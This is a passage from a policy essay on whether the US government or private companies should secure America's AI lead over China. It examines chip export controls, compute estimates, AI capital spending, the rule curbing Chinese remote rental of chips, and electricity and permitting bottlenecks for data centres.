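Most of the authors' evidence on energy and talent concerns things the state withholds. They describe long waits to connect to the grid, environmental assessments that take years, and a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. If a company is willing to pay for a power plant but can't get permission to build it, the obstacle is the government rather than a limit of private enterprise. The government has either failed to do its job or decided that something else matters more. Neighbours may have good reasons to oppose a data centre, and the authors accept that some of the delays are justified.

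Private companies can do only part of the work of counter-intelligence, which means detecting and stopping foreign spies. They can protect their networks and screen their staff, but they have no intelligence service to find out what a foreign government is planning. The proposal is for the state to share warnings of foreign hacking attempts, help vet international recruits and advise on security procedures, much as it already does for defence contractors. This is a real limit of private companies, though it applies to any industry that foreign spies target.

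A company's incentives can diverge from the country's because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on others and that the company therefore doesn't count. As an invented example, suppose a $1 billion security measure would make the theft of an AI company's best model 20 percentage points less likely. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and the rest of the country $8 billion. The measure saves the company an expected $0.4 billion (20% of $2 billion), which is less than its price, so the company won't buy it. But it saves the country as a whole an expected $2 billion (20% of $10 billion), so the country would be better off if the company did. A well-run company could make this choice without being careless or unpatriotic.

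Similarly, a chip designer that sells to China keeps the revenue, while American model developers and the armed forces bear much of the harm from a stronger competitor. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that corporate lobbying is partly legitimate democratic activity and partly corrosive to national security interests. He also thinks government should handle unlikely but severe dangers, such as bioterrorism, that nobody else has an incentive to address. A Project Syndicate commentary published after DeepSeek's R1 appeared is much harsher. It blames the AI industry's arrogance and greed for the West's failure to protect its lead, and calls for a public-private effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

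Turk (2025), in *Testimony of David M. Turk*, told a House committee that companies lack both some of the necessary expertise and a perspective that "takes into account all relevant considerations". More expertise would not broaden that perspective, because a company can understand a risk perfectly and still not count other people's losses when it makes decisions.

The grand bargain makes more sense for some of these problems than for others. If the government is withholding permits and visas, it can grant them without asking for anything in return. A bargain makes more sense for counter-intelligence, because the government can reasonably insist that companies meet strict security standards before it shares secrets with them. It can also make sense where incentives diverge, since the government could pay for extra security or make it a condition of help. Even there, the government has other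 options, such as banning a chip sale, which doesn't require the seller's agreement.

### The case for getting out of the way

The Trump administration has mostly seen the problem as obstruction. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published in July, a few months before the essay, says the private sector must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The Plan's account of electricity is close to Buchanan and Collins's. It says American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid, and that environmental permitting makes it almost impossible to build quickly enough.

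The Plan's main remedy is to make building easier. It would exempt more data-centre work from detailed environmental review, consider a single nationwide water permit for data centres, and open federal land to data centres and their power plants. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that one of the three executive orders accompanying the Plan aimed to speed up federal permitting.

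Officials have put the idea more bluntly. MeriTalk reported that Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said America had to "let the private sector cook" and that infrastructure was mainly a matter of permits and power generation, the one area where he thought China had an advantage. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress that government must "get out of the way", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Wright also called AI the next Manhattan Project, but that comparison fits his argument poorly because the government ran the Manhattan Project.

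One strength of this position is that it deals directly with the constraint companies complain about most without giving officials new power over what companies build. It also fits the record so far, in which private companies have kept the lead with little direction. But the administration hasn't applied the principle of getting out of companies' way to visas. Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* points out that the Plan omits immigration. Lawfare describes an event at which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was asked about recruiting the world's best AI talent and talked mostly about electricians and other skilled trades. Applying the principle consistently would mean making it easier to hire foreign researchers too.

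The Plan also gives the government a role that goes well beyond removing red tape. It calls for stricter enforcement of export controls, new controls on parts for chip-making machines, CAISI tests of frontier models, and help for developers in protecting their work from hackers and insiders. It proposes agreements that would give the military priority access to computing in a national emergency.

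The administration has been less consistent in practice. A week before the Plan appeared, it approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a powerful chip for running AI models. According to Just Security, the administration preferred keeping Nvidia's market share in China to denying China the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology welcomed the Plan's proposed security standards for military and intelligence data centres, but added that private frontier laboratories need such protection too and that most aren't ready for the most capable state attackers.

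Sacks restated the case for a hands-off approach after the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he complained America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal approval of new models. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. Sacks argued instead for "permissionless innovation", which he credits with winning the internet for America.

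Kimi K3 is poor evidence for that argument. The federal testing process created in June was voluntary and only weeks old, so it can't have slowed American companies much before K3 came out. Sacks may still be right that mandatory approval would slow them in future. Evidence for this would be American models that waited for approval while Chinese developers caught up. The internet is also a mixed precedent, since its forerunner was a government-funded network.

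### Why removing obstacles takes work

Buchanan and Collins would probably reply that the government has to work actively to remove obstacles on time, and that simply doing less won't get a power line built across several states. They compare AI with nineteenth-century American railways. Private companies did most of the planning and construction, while the government organised the laws and permits and set standards for track gauges, brakes and couplings.

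The administration's own proposals support this reply. In Department of Energy testimony on the 2026 budget, Wright asked for investment in transmission and public-private partnerships as well as faster permits. Washington also doesn't directly control many of the obstacles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* counts more than 1,200 AI-related bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, some of which would have stopped new data centres altogether. Removing federal barriers doesn't overcome a state's refusal, so federal officials have to persuade the state, pay it or override it. The Action Plan suggests withholding some federal money from states with burdensome AI rules. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), Vivek Chilukuri sees this as an attempt to achieve much the same effect as the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress had dropped.

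The reply is right about the work involved, but it doesn't show that the country needs a grand bargain. A permitting office with enough staff could serve an AI company as it would a steelmaker, without either company owing the government anything in return. Some obstacles, such as a visa fee that the administration itself introduced, take little effort to remove. Making permits part of a deal could even do harm, because officials who can trade permits for favours have a reason to keep them scarce.

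The authors have a better argument for a bargain, which is that the government needs the companies' help as well. They point out that France and Britain invented the tank but Germany was the first to master its use. They fear that American companies will invent the best AI and that the American military will be slow to adopt it. This could happen even if the companies kept their lead, so the argument doesn't depend on the five steps above. The military needs engineers who understand the models, and most of them work for the companies.

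By spring 2026, some people on the right were also asking for more government involvement in security. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, called new model releases "national security events" because of the models' hacking abilities. The Civitas Institute describes reports that the White House was considering reviewing models before release. It also describes a remark by Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, that a process like the one for approving drugs might be necessary.

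Buchanan's own proposals had also become firmer. The 2025 essay favoured voluntary testing through CAISI. In May 2026, Buchanan and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, wrote *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.* (2026) in the New York Times. They recommended tighter controls on chip exports and mandatory safety audits of frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Both measures address costs that companies leave out of their own accounts, and the government could impose both without offering them anything in exchange.

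## Computing power: chips and the money to buy them

Compute is the input in which the United States is furthest ahead of China, and private companies have paid for nearly all of it. How far ahead depends on what one compares:

| What is compared | American advantage |
| --- | --- |
| Compute available to the leading laboratories, including what they rent abroad | about 16 to 1 |
| New AI compute delivered to each country, 2022 to mid-2026 | more than 7 to 1 |
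| Compute in large AI clusters in each country, 2025 | about 5 to 1 |
| Expected capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2026 | about 7.5 to 1 |
| Output of AI chips, measured by computing power | about 50 to 1 |

### How analysts count chips

The 16-to-1 figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk, it compares the top laboratories in each country rather than the countries as a whole, and it includes chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

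Epoch AI estimated chip deliveries to each country from customs records and chip production data. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reported that the United States received 60–63% of the world's new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips over the whole period but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker on average. The gap between laboratories is probably wider than the gap between countries, because many Chinese companies and local data centres share China's chips.

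The cluster figures count sites where many chips work together. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* gives China 14–15%. Both use Epoch AI's data, which can miss clusters that their owners don't disclose. The 50 to 1 figure for output is from 80,000 Hours. It presumably counts chips designed by American companies as American, since factories in Taiwan make most of them.

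Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's peak number of calculations per second by that of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. The measure leaves out memory and software, so it probably overstates the value of Chinese chips, which are weak in both.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total compute in two ways in April 2026. One writer added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad. Another estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models. They compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. They trust the number only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because outsiders know little about smuggling and rental.

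Epoch AI used financial reports and analysts' estimates to put the world's total AI computing power above 15 million H100 equivalents in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. ChinaTalk's estimate would give China nearly a fifth of that total. This is about twice China's share of deliveries, partly because ChinaTalk includes chips located in other countries. If China had double ChinaTalk's estimate, the United States would still have about twice as much computing power as China.

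The advantage also seems to be growing. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its own AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is more than two-thirds of what ChinaTalk had estimated for the whole of China that spring. Chinese start-ups are even further behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

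### What the companies are spending

Estimates of American capital spending for 2026 run from $670 billion to $770 billion. The lower figure is from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who put it at about 2% of American GDP. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reached the higher figure by extending the trend in hyperscalers' spending, which it expects to pass $1 trillion in 2027. Its forecast for the first quarter was within 1% of the actual $156.1 billion. Four quarters at that rate would total only $624 billion, so the $770 billion estimate depends on spending continuing to rise through the year.

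*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would spend about $764 billion, and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance about $102 billion. Spending was growing by more than 80% a year in China and by roughly 76% in the United States. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese spending would hardly change for years.

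Chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, so buyers have to earn their money back quickly. Suppose American companies buy $700 billion of equipment in one year and write it off evenly over five. That costs them $140 billion a year before they pay for power or staff or make any profit. If they spend the same amount every year, the annual cost rises to $280 billion in the second year and $700 billion in the fifth. The real cost is somewhat lower because part of the money goes on buildings that last for decades.

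OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That is little more than a third of the $140 billion. In the third quarter, the company took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), which implies that it spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

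OpenAI is only part of the industry. Anthropic and Google also sell AI, cloud companies rent out computing, and Meta uses AI to sell more advertising, which doesn't show up as AI revenue. Nvidia's sales shouldn't be added to the industry's AI revenue. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, but much of that is the hyperscalers' spending, recorded a second time as Nvidia's revenue.

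Investors grew more nervous that autumn. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction.

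### The optimists' reply

Optimists say companies are spending so much because they can't keep up with demand. 80,000 Hours notes that Amazon expects to run short of computing power for its customers this year and next. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier. The largest buyers also have profitable businesses in advertising, software and retail, so they can absorb losses on AI that would bankrupt a start-up.

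Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model helps quantify this argument. They estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity, or about $2.4 billion a year. They value the data centre at roughly $10 billion, based on a working life of twelve years plus whatever it is worth at the end. If these estimates are right, companies building data centres are acting sensibly even at current prices.

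The result depends heavily on chip rental prices and on how long the equipment keeps earning. If rental prices halved, revenue would halve too, but the cost of chips already installed would stay the same. Spread over twelve years, $700 billion comes to about $58 billion a year, compared with $140 billion a year over five. The authors say that many of their assumptions are contestable and that the trends matter more than any one figure.

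Much of the demand for data centres comes from AI developers, some of which pay their data centre rent partly with investors' money. A data centre can therefore be profitable while its main customer isn't, but only as long as someone keeps funding that customer. CNAS points to "circular financing" among the leading companies, in which, for example, a chip designer invests in a developer that then buys its chips. Such deals can make demand look more independent than it is, and they spread the losses if one company fails.

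CNAS also worries that a company could become too big to fail. If one provider ran so much of the economy and the armed forces that its collapse would be a disaster, officials would have to rescue it and could hardly threaten it with penalties that might ruin it. Knowing this, its managers and investors could take bigger risks. But breaking the industry into many small developers would make it harder for the government to control access to dangerous models or to get everyone to follow the same safety practices.

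### What would happen if the money stopped

Funding did not stop when share prices fell in the autumn. Twelve days after the worst fall, Nvidia reported that its revenue had doubled. But investors can withdraw whenever they expect poor returns, regardless of the country's interest, and this is a limit of the private-sector model.

If investors stopped funding AI developers, the United States would not lose its lead immediately. Developers that depend on investors' money would suffer first, while Google could keep paying from its profits. If a developer went bankrupt, its chips, data centres and models would pass to creditors or competitors, and its researchers would find other jobs, so the United States might still have the best models.

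If American companies stopped buying chips, the United States would lose the growth in its compute, and the damage would build up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that American laboratories have 16 units of compute, Chinese ones have one, and the Chinese amount doubles every year. If American companies stopped buying for one year, they would still be ahead by 8 to 1. If they stopped for four years, China would draw level, or do so sooner if old American chips broke down. AI chips age much faster than the fibre-optic cables laid by companies that went bankrupt in the telecoms crash of 2000, which stayed useful for decades.

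Chinese developers might not keep doubling. They rely heavily on American chips and learn from American models, so a slump in the United States would slow them as well. But it would also leave Nvidia with chips Americans no longer wanted and a much stronger reason to press for permission to sell them to China.

### What money can't buy quickly

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips but don't manufacture them. TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, and it produces its most advanced ones mostly in Taiwan. New factories take years to build and need machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. If every American AI developer raised twice as much money tomorrow, chip prices would rise before supply did.

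China claims Taiwan, and a war or blockade could cut off the supply of chips made there. That would hurt Chinese developers too, because the American chips they use come from the same factories. But China would still have its own chip makers, though they are weak, and the American advantage would stop growing. Neither Nvidia nor its customers can do much about the risk of war. Washington has subsidised factories at home and bought part of Intel, but a state-run AI programme would still have to wait its turn for chips from TSMC.

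China's chip makers have problems that money hasn't yet solved. At SMIC, the country's main manufacturer, an estimated 26% of the chips made with its leading process work, compared with 90% at TSMC, according to CNAS figures cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. SMIC therefore has to make about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones. Huawei's best chip is also only about half as powerful as Nvidia's four-year-old H100.

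Memory is scarce for everyone. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and only a few companies can make it in volume. According to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the world's available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). Rich AI companies can outbid phone makers for memory, but their spending doesn't quickly increase the total supply.

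The shortage is worse for China because the United States has banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to it since December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest. The shortage may ease in time, since the Chinese memory maker CXMT has started small-scale production of an advanced type of memory.

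### Selling chips to China

American model developers benefit when China is short of chips, but American chip designers would rather sell to both countries, so their interests can diverge from the country's. China accounted for 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the export controls and about 17% by October 2024, according to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*.

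The second Trump administration has changed its mind several times about which interest should come first. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. In May it announced that it wouldn't enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most of the world. At the same time, it warned that training models in foreign data centres for Chinese companies could raise a "red flag" about military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In July it allowed H20 sales again.

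In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the U.S. government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 there, in exchange for a 25% share.

In principle, a charge can make a company take account of the harm it does to others, but the size of the charge would have to match the harm. The amount collected under these percentages depends on the price of the chips instead. The money does not go to the model developers who face stronger competition. The deals also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales that it was meant to judge on security grounds.

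In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, formalized the new policy in a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the rule, officials review licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. A seller can ship to China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to users in the United States. It must also show that exports won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.

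These conditions protect American buyers from shortages but do little to limit how much computing power China gains. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so those chips would add nearly a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute.

Beijing warned Chinese companies against Nvidia's H20 in August 2025, as Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported, and later told them to hold off buying the H200 to protect China's chip industry. By May 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market.

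Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's hardware. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 they bought more than a million of its graphics cards, which are normally used for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits. Others smuggled chips. One network relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. But enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

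### Renting them abroad

Renting chips abroad was a bigger gap in the export controls than smuggling. A Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could still legally use one in another country over the internet. ByteDance had access to 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by NDTV, and used a cluster in Norway. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers to train a model. They carried their training data on hard drives in suitcases because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and they planned to fly home with the finished model.

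BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service, not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency then lobbied for a new law, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to control rental. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in January 2026. In May, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences to receive advanced chips, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. This didn't settle whether those subsidiaries could rent chips owned by someone else.

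BIS restricted the rental of computing power on 16 November 2026, without waiting for the new law. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the terms. Companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers chips already in place, and operators that were serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

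The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's calculations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,980 trillion calculations on 8-bit values), so the limit equals about 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The engineers in Malaysia had rented around 2,400 chips, assuming the usual eight per server. A small company can still rent enough chips for modest projects, but a frontier developer can't train a flagship model under the limit.

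The rule's timing was partly due to a scandal. A week earlier, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* and other outlets, Huang had briefly resigned over an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials reportedly believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. China rejects that account. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, wrote on X that the controversy had driven the rule. But officials already knew about the problem, having warned about training for Chinese companies abroad eighteen months before.

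### The effect on Chinese laboratories

Early reports suggest that the rule matters. Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers foreign suppliers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that the company expects the time between major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. A person who knows the company's operations said that capacity inside China couldn't make up the difference. Moonshot has been looking for more compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chip makers about training on their processors.

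Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A source told Reuters that the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule is very unlikely to have caused the initial delay, because it took effect only on 19 November. The source attributed the initial delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs.

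All this comes from anonymous insiders about a week after the rule took effect. The estimate for Moonshot also describes a complete loss of foreign compute, which may not happen, because BIS will consider licences case by case and data centres in Europe may find ways to keep their customers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a possible gap of up to nine months, two or three months more than the best estimates for December 2026. Whether the gap grows that much will not be clear until the next round of Chinese flagship models.

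### Whether to sell

Supporters of selling chips to China argue that the revenue pays for research into the next generation of chips. They also want to keep China dependent on American technology. According to Transformer, David Sacks has argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to build its own. A ban would give Huawei a captive market, but if Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei will find it harder to win them over, and Washington can still threaten to cut off the supply.

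Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that heavy reliance on restrictions can alienate allies and encourage them to look for suppliers outside American control. Egan therefore wants Washington to promote American computing abroad. This doesn't require selling to China, and Egan also recommends stronger enforcement of the controls on Chinese access.

Opponents of selling reply that American chip makers lose little revenue by forgoing Chinese sales while chips are scarce. If Amazon can't get enough computing power, an American company will buy any chip that doesn't go to China. Nvidia then gains from a Chinese sale only the extra amount the Chinese customer would pay, plus the hope of keeping that customer. China, meanwhile, gets computing power, which is what it most lacks. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's difficulty and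 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, also argues that a shortage of compute is what holds them back.

Beijing's behaviour is a problem for the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. When Washington offered the H200, Chinese officials told companies to wait, and regulators have told new data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese chips. A government determined to become independent won't stay dependent just because Nvidia is willing to sell. Supporters of sales can answer that years of American bans led Beijing to seek independence, and they may be right. But that would be hard to reverse now, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027 anyway.

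As long as American buyers want every chip they can get, the case against selling to China looks stronger. It would weaken if a slump left Nvidia with unsold stock, or if Huawei's chips became good enough that a ban made little difference to China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the gap with American models would probably widen in the near term, but that China's AI industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Opponents of selling could therefore be right in the near term, and supporters later on.

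Nvidia's wish to sell to China shows a limit of relying on private firms, since no company can be expected to turn away customers to protect its country's lead in AI models. The years of unrestricted chip rental were more a failure of government. Under pressure from companies that wanted to sell, Washington moved slowly, reversed itself and for a time took a share of the proceeds.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group calls 2027 "a critical year" for China's own chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build training systems around its processors, but nobody yet knows whether these systems can run reliably for as long as it takes to train a larger model. If they can, the rental rule will have delayed Chinese developers by some months and given Huawei new customers. Otherwise, Moonshot and similar developers will have to train smaller models or wait.

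## Electricity and permission to build

American companies own or rent most of the world's advanced AI chips but can use them only where they can get electricity. In autumn 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it had become more accurate to say "we're short on power" than short on chips, according to the newsletter ruima (2025). China has plenty of electricity but too few efficient chips to use it for computing.

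### How a data centre gets its power

Most large data centres run on electricity from the grid. High-voltage transmission lines carry it long distances from power plants, and transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use. The largest planned data centres will each need several gigawatts. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is about what a typical nuclear power plant produces.

Before building, a developer needs permission to use the land, usually from local or state government, and applies to the local utility for a grid connection. The utility or the regional grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network across a wide area, then studies whether existing lines can carry the extra load and what upgrades they would need. New power plants go through a similar study, and the list of waiting applicants is called the interconnection queue. According to Works in Progress, the median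 wait for a power plant to connect has grown from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that wind and solar projects, which are smaller and more numerous than traditional power plants, have overwhelmed a process from an earlier era.

Their Carnegie study and Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) give rough times for each step:

| Step | Who controls it | How long it takes |
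| --- | --- | --- |
| Zoning and other land permits | Local and state governments | Often years |
| Federal environmental review, where it applies | Federal agencies | Can take years |
| New transmission line | Mainly state utility commissions | More than 10 years on average |
| Grid connection for a power plant | Utilities and grid operators, under federal rules | 4–6 years |
| Grid connection for a data centre | Utilities and grid operators | 1–3 years, but up to 7 in northern Virginia |
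| Construction of a gigawatt data centre | The developer | Up to 2 years |

A company can work on some of these steps at the same time, but it can't run a data centre at full power until it has finished every step that applies. New transmission lines take the longest, largely because state regulators have to approve them. The United States built only 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014. Developers therefore look for sites near existing lines, where the main wait is for the connection. Equipment can also delay them, since large transformers now take more than two years to arrive in North America, up from one year before the pandemic.

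Many companies avoid the queue for grid connections by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI guide, Ostrovsky (2026) reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days this way. Most companies need one to two years to get the equipment, but generating power on site can still save them a year or more. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, partly because operators need spare turbines or batteries in case something fails. It also becomes difficult at several gigawatts, and GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028.

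Most operators treat turbines as a temporary power source until they get a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical American project takes 24 months from approval to first operation, compared with 42 months in Germany. They say the American figure would be closer to Germany's without on-site power.

### The case that electricity is the binding constraint

Anthropic estimates that American AI will need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, including the capacity of existing data centres. It based this on outside forecasts, including one from RAND that AI could require 117 gigawatts worldwide by then, and on the American share of the world's data-centre power use, which was almost half. The company expects training a single frontier model to require a 5-gigawatt data centre in 2028. A handful of competing American developers would therefore need 20–25 gigawatts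 for training, and running the finished models for customers should take roughly as much again or more. In July 2025 Anthropic said the country wasn't on track to meet this need, because construction takes up to two years and developers would need most of their permits by 2026.

Two papers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, agree that electricity is scarce. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls it the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* estimates that data centres will need another 40–90 gigawatts by 2030, and says that after two decades of nearly flat demand the power sector has "essentially zero" spare capacity. OpenAI helped pay for the second study. OpenAI and Anthropic both want more electricity, so they benefit if people believe it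 is scarce.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre and found that opening a year late would cost the owner $543 million over the life of the project, while paying double for electricity throughout would cost $441 million. A company should therefore be willing to pay twice the usual price for power if that lets it open a year sooner. This supports CSIS's emphasis on how quickly companies can get power, though long waits for a connection don't prove that the country as a whole is short of electricity.

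China connected 429 gigawatts of new power capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal. After touring China's AI industry, the technology analyst Rui Ma told Fortune (2025) that people there consider power for data centres a "solved problem". Anthropic says that construction permits in China typically take three to six months, partly because officials can skip environmental reviews and are rewarded for meeting national targets.

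The 429 gigawatts is rated capacity, the most that the new plants could produce at one moment. Wind and solar made up 83% of it, and they run well below their maximum for much of the year. If they averaged a fifth of their rated capacity, for example, China's 356 gigawatts of new wind and solar would supply about 71 gigawatts. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, which reports another 434 gigawatts of Chinese wind and solar in 2025, also warns that rated capacity overstates output. China is also well ahead in actual output, which is a fairer comparison. It generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024.

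### What was built in 2025 and 2026

The United States added 53 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and companies planned to add a record 86 gigawatts in 2026, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) from EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. Solar made up 51% of the 2026 plans, batteries 28% and wind 14%, leaving only about 6 gigawatts for everything else, including gas. Batteries store electricity rather than generate it, so they help a data centre through the evening but not through a week of cloudy weather.

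AI data centres kept opening, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts their worldwide capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the American share was about three-quarters, like its share of large AI clusters, the United States had roughly 22 gigawatts. It would then have to add a little over 9 gigawatts a year to reach Anthropic's figure of 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But OpenAI's Stargate project had only 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, out of more than 9 gigawatts projected for 2029.

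The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025, and that electricity use at those built for AI grew even faster.

Power could be scarce even if no chips sat idle, because developers usually have chips delivered at the end of construction and can order them later if they expect to wait for power. The scarcity of chips and memory in 2026 is better evidence that buyers had power, since they are unlikely to have bid so hard for hardware they couldn't plug in. Electricity was probably one of several constraints on American AI that year, and a more serious one in crowded places such as northern Virginia than in Texas.

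### What electricity costs compared with chips

Epoch AI's researchers think power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe, mainly because AI companies can afford to pay a lot for it. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $700 million at $80 per megawatt-hour, close to the price in the Carnegie model.

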